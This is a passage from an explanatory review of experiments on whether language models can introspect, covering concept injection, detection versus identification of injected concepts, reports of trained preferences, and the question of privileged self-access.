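- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the model, and not through words the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about its state before reporting it, instead of just putting the state into words.

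The ratings studied by Martorell and Bianchi show some grounding, because steering changes them, but they show little accuracy about the model's state before the question. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If an injection makes a model more likely to say "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" without having detected anything about its state. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an injected thought, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey accepts that this evidence is indirect.

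An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injection before correctly naming the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it answer "yes" more often.

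In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then described the ocean as calm. Steering can therefore change what a model writes without making its self-report accurate.

The ability generalised to new concepts to some extent. Opus 4.1 succeeded with some concepts of every kind tested, and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice". The ability depended more on the prompt than on the concept. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. Most other Claude models did worse, and base models had no success beyond their false alarms.

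Another experiment tested whether a model uses an earlier internal state when it isn't asked to describe that state. Lindsey inserted a random word such as "bread" as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. Injecting the "bread" concept before the reply made Opus 4.1 more likely to call the word intentional, but injecting it afterwards did not.

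Here the model's answer did depend on a state from before the question. But the most effective layer was just over halfway through the model. The best layer for detecting injected thoughts was about two-thirds of the way through, and it had no effect on this task. Success on both tasks therefore isn't evidence of one general ability, and Lindsey suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

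### New prompts, concepts and models

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated the injection and the question more strictly in time. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed an earlier exchange, and stopped the injection before asking about it. When they asked a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document about how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

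The effect depended heavily on wording. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from 50.1% (chance) to 84% across 24 prompts. The best prompt paired a vague question about whether a concept seemed salient with a block of meaningless filler text, so high accuracy did not require an accurate explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A score below 50% means injection made "yes" less likely.

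The injections also raised the probability of answering "yes" to some unrelated questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. These were questions that people and models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several prompts, the probability rose more for these questions than for the question about injection. General uncertainty could therefore explain part of the effect.

It could not easily explain how the model identified the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested nine concepts. Under the best prompt for this task, the model assigned a probability of 99.9% to "programming" when that was the injected concept, and 89% to "death" when that was. It never identified "cats" or "bread". These figures come from translating the activations at layer 62 into answers, and the signal weakened in the last layers before the model's output. A report could therefore leave out much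 of the information the model had.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate an injected concept rather than identify it. They injected a concept at one of ten words or made no change, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the first output token, so the model could not use its own text as evidence.

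The test used new words at the ten positions but reused concepts from an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the layer and strength of the injection and kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. The positions had several kinds of labels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the labels were the digits 0 to 9, in order or shuffled.

| Model | Injection located, in order | Injection located, shuffled | Correct "none", in order | Correct "none", shuffled |
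|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48 | 44 | 97 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 36 | 70 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84 | 62 | 93 | 90 |

All the location scores are well above the 10% expected from guessing the position. But shuffling the digits halved Llama's score, and Llama answered "none" on only 4 of 30 trials without an injection. It could still locate many injections, but its reports that one had occurred gave almost no information about whether one had. The location scores are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that the models had already located well.

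The researchers then looked for the components responsible. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from one position to another. In each model, they found a group of 32 "gate" heads that influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that influenced which position it named. When they combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at a second position, the model usually named the second position.

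Zou and colleagues found the heads using only digits in order, but the same heads were effective on average across six sets of labels, including letters and number words. The mechanism therefore depended less on format than the models' accuracy did. But the heads were specific to each model, and the experiment tested only reports of position.

### What does the model detect?

A model could correctly answer "yes" because it detected something unusual, without identifying what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment in large open models. The models could often detect an injection but could not reliably identify the concept. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name its concept correctly, so detection may be a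 separate and simpler process.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether even detection concerns the model's internal state. In Lindsey's design, every injection makes the model's state unusual and nothing else does, so a model could succeed by reporting anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

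Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified these prompts as injections. This alone is weak evidence against them, since their only options were to report an injection or no injection. When Singh and colleagues added an option for manipulation through the prompt, both models still failed to distinguish the source of the disturbance. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

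Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. For example, a person may notice that a tune is stuck in their head without remembering where they heard it. The experiment therefore weakens the evidence for introspection but does not show that introspection is absent. Zou and colleagues go further and argue that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

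Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, examined how demanding it is to locate an injection. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to the activations for one of them. They compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe at the position where the answer would start. Chance accuracy was 11.1%.

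| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The network's basic design therefore carries traces of the injection forward, and the model only needs to learn to use them. The model's answers were right 89.6% of the time when the researchers added the vector at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they added it at the same relative strength at the seventh.

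Half of the vectors pointed in random directions. Accuracy on the other half can't exceed 100%, so the released model must have located at least 79% of the random ones. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, models located random injections less often than chance. The two tasks look alike, but the first can be solved without detecting a meaningful concept. Injection strength may explain the difference in results, so success on one task is weak evidence about the other.

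### Reports of trained preferences

An injected vector is an unnatural state, and a model may be better or worse at reporting states that arise in other ways. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead trained models to have particular preferences. Qwen3-32B learned to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had five random weights, for features such as noise and price, and the better option was the one with the higher value of

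U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where each p is a weight and each x is the option's rescaled value on that feature. The training data contained only choices and never stated the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. They compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices.

After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model was not trained to report the weights, so what it learned from making choices transferred to describing them. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from common sense.

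For each new character, the researchers then trained a small add-on to each version of the model on choices for that character. Accurate reporting carried over to new characters in the later version. The researchers studied only pairs of add-ons in which the correlation was above 0.9 for the later version's reports and below 0.3 for the earlier version's, so the results don't show how often this happens.

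For each of the 32 pairs, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports relied on more of the learned changes behind the choices than inaccurate reports did. However, the two groups overlapped, so a low score for one model would not show that its reports were inaccurate.

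Smaller Qwen models did not report accurately after the same training. They all learned to choose well, but the reports of the 4B and 8B models were negatively correlated with their choices. A 14B model reported much more accurately when the researchers trained only its early layers. The researchers suggest that the preferences have to be stored in early enough layers for later layers to report them.

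These are also preferences that the model assigns to a character, such as how Prometheus chooses a hotel. The model could report them as learned facts about Prometheus without monitoring its own current state. The experiment is strong evidence that training a model on a behaviour can produce accurate reports of that behaviour, but weaker evidence that a model can report its current state.

### Could another model report the state as well?

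People seem to know some of their own mental states in a way that others can't, which philosophers call privileged access. For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself eat, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains. If a second model can describe the first model's state from the text alone as well as the first model can, the first model may also be relying on the text.

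In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as requiring a method of learning about one's own state that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models, and an outside model can estimate it from the same text. A correct report of temperature therefore doesn't show privileged access.

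The same objection applies to the earlier experiment in which models learned from labelled examples to report where their activations lay along a direction. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them. These classifiers matched the models' predictions when the labels were based on the main directions of variation in the activations. When the labels were instead based on a random direction unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. The original success therefore gives little evidence that models read their own activations.

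Equal accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks access to its internal state, however. A model's activations depend on its input and weights, so a similar model can often predict them from the same input. The first model could still be using its internal state to answer. Concept injection helps because it changes the state without changing the text, so an outside model that sees only the prompt has no information about the change.

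In 2024, Binder and colleagues reported evidence of privileged access without injection. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model did better. Song, Hu and Mahowald replied in 2025 that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. In their tests on knowledge of language, they found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity would explain.

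Lindsey accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, and attributes this to access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't think it requires awareness of how they process information. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a model asked what it would do can work through the situation and report the result. No other model can do this in exactly the same way, but the model needn't represent anything about its own states. They therefore consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense.

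Their stronger requirement is hard to test through reports alone. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually long. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but few people would call this self-knowledge. Experiments on the model's internal components, such as those by Zou and colleagues, are a better way to distinguish such a rule from something more complex.

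Others think the requirement of privileged access is too strict. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), point to philosophical accounts that give it a smaller role. On some of these accounts, people often infer their own states from evidence, much as they infer the states of others. A model that did the same could still be introspecting, even if an observer could reach the same conclusion.

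*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defends the more demanding idea and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. But performance didn't carry over easily between models or tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that introspection is a distinct ability and not a surface-level one. The same result would occur if models had learned several narrow skills, each for a particular kind of question.

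Privileged access matters more for some uses of a report than for others. Someone who wants to know whether a model is in a certain state can use an accurate report even if another model could have produced it. But if another model could predict a model's rating of its own strain equally well from the conversation, asking the model for the rating adds no information about its state.
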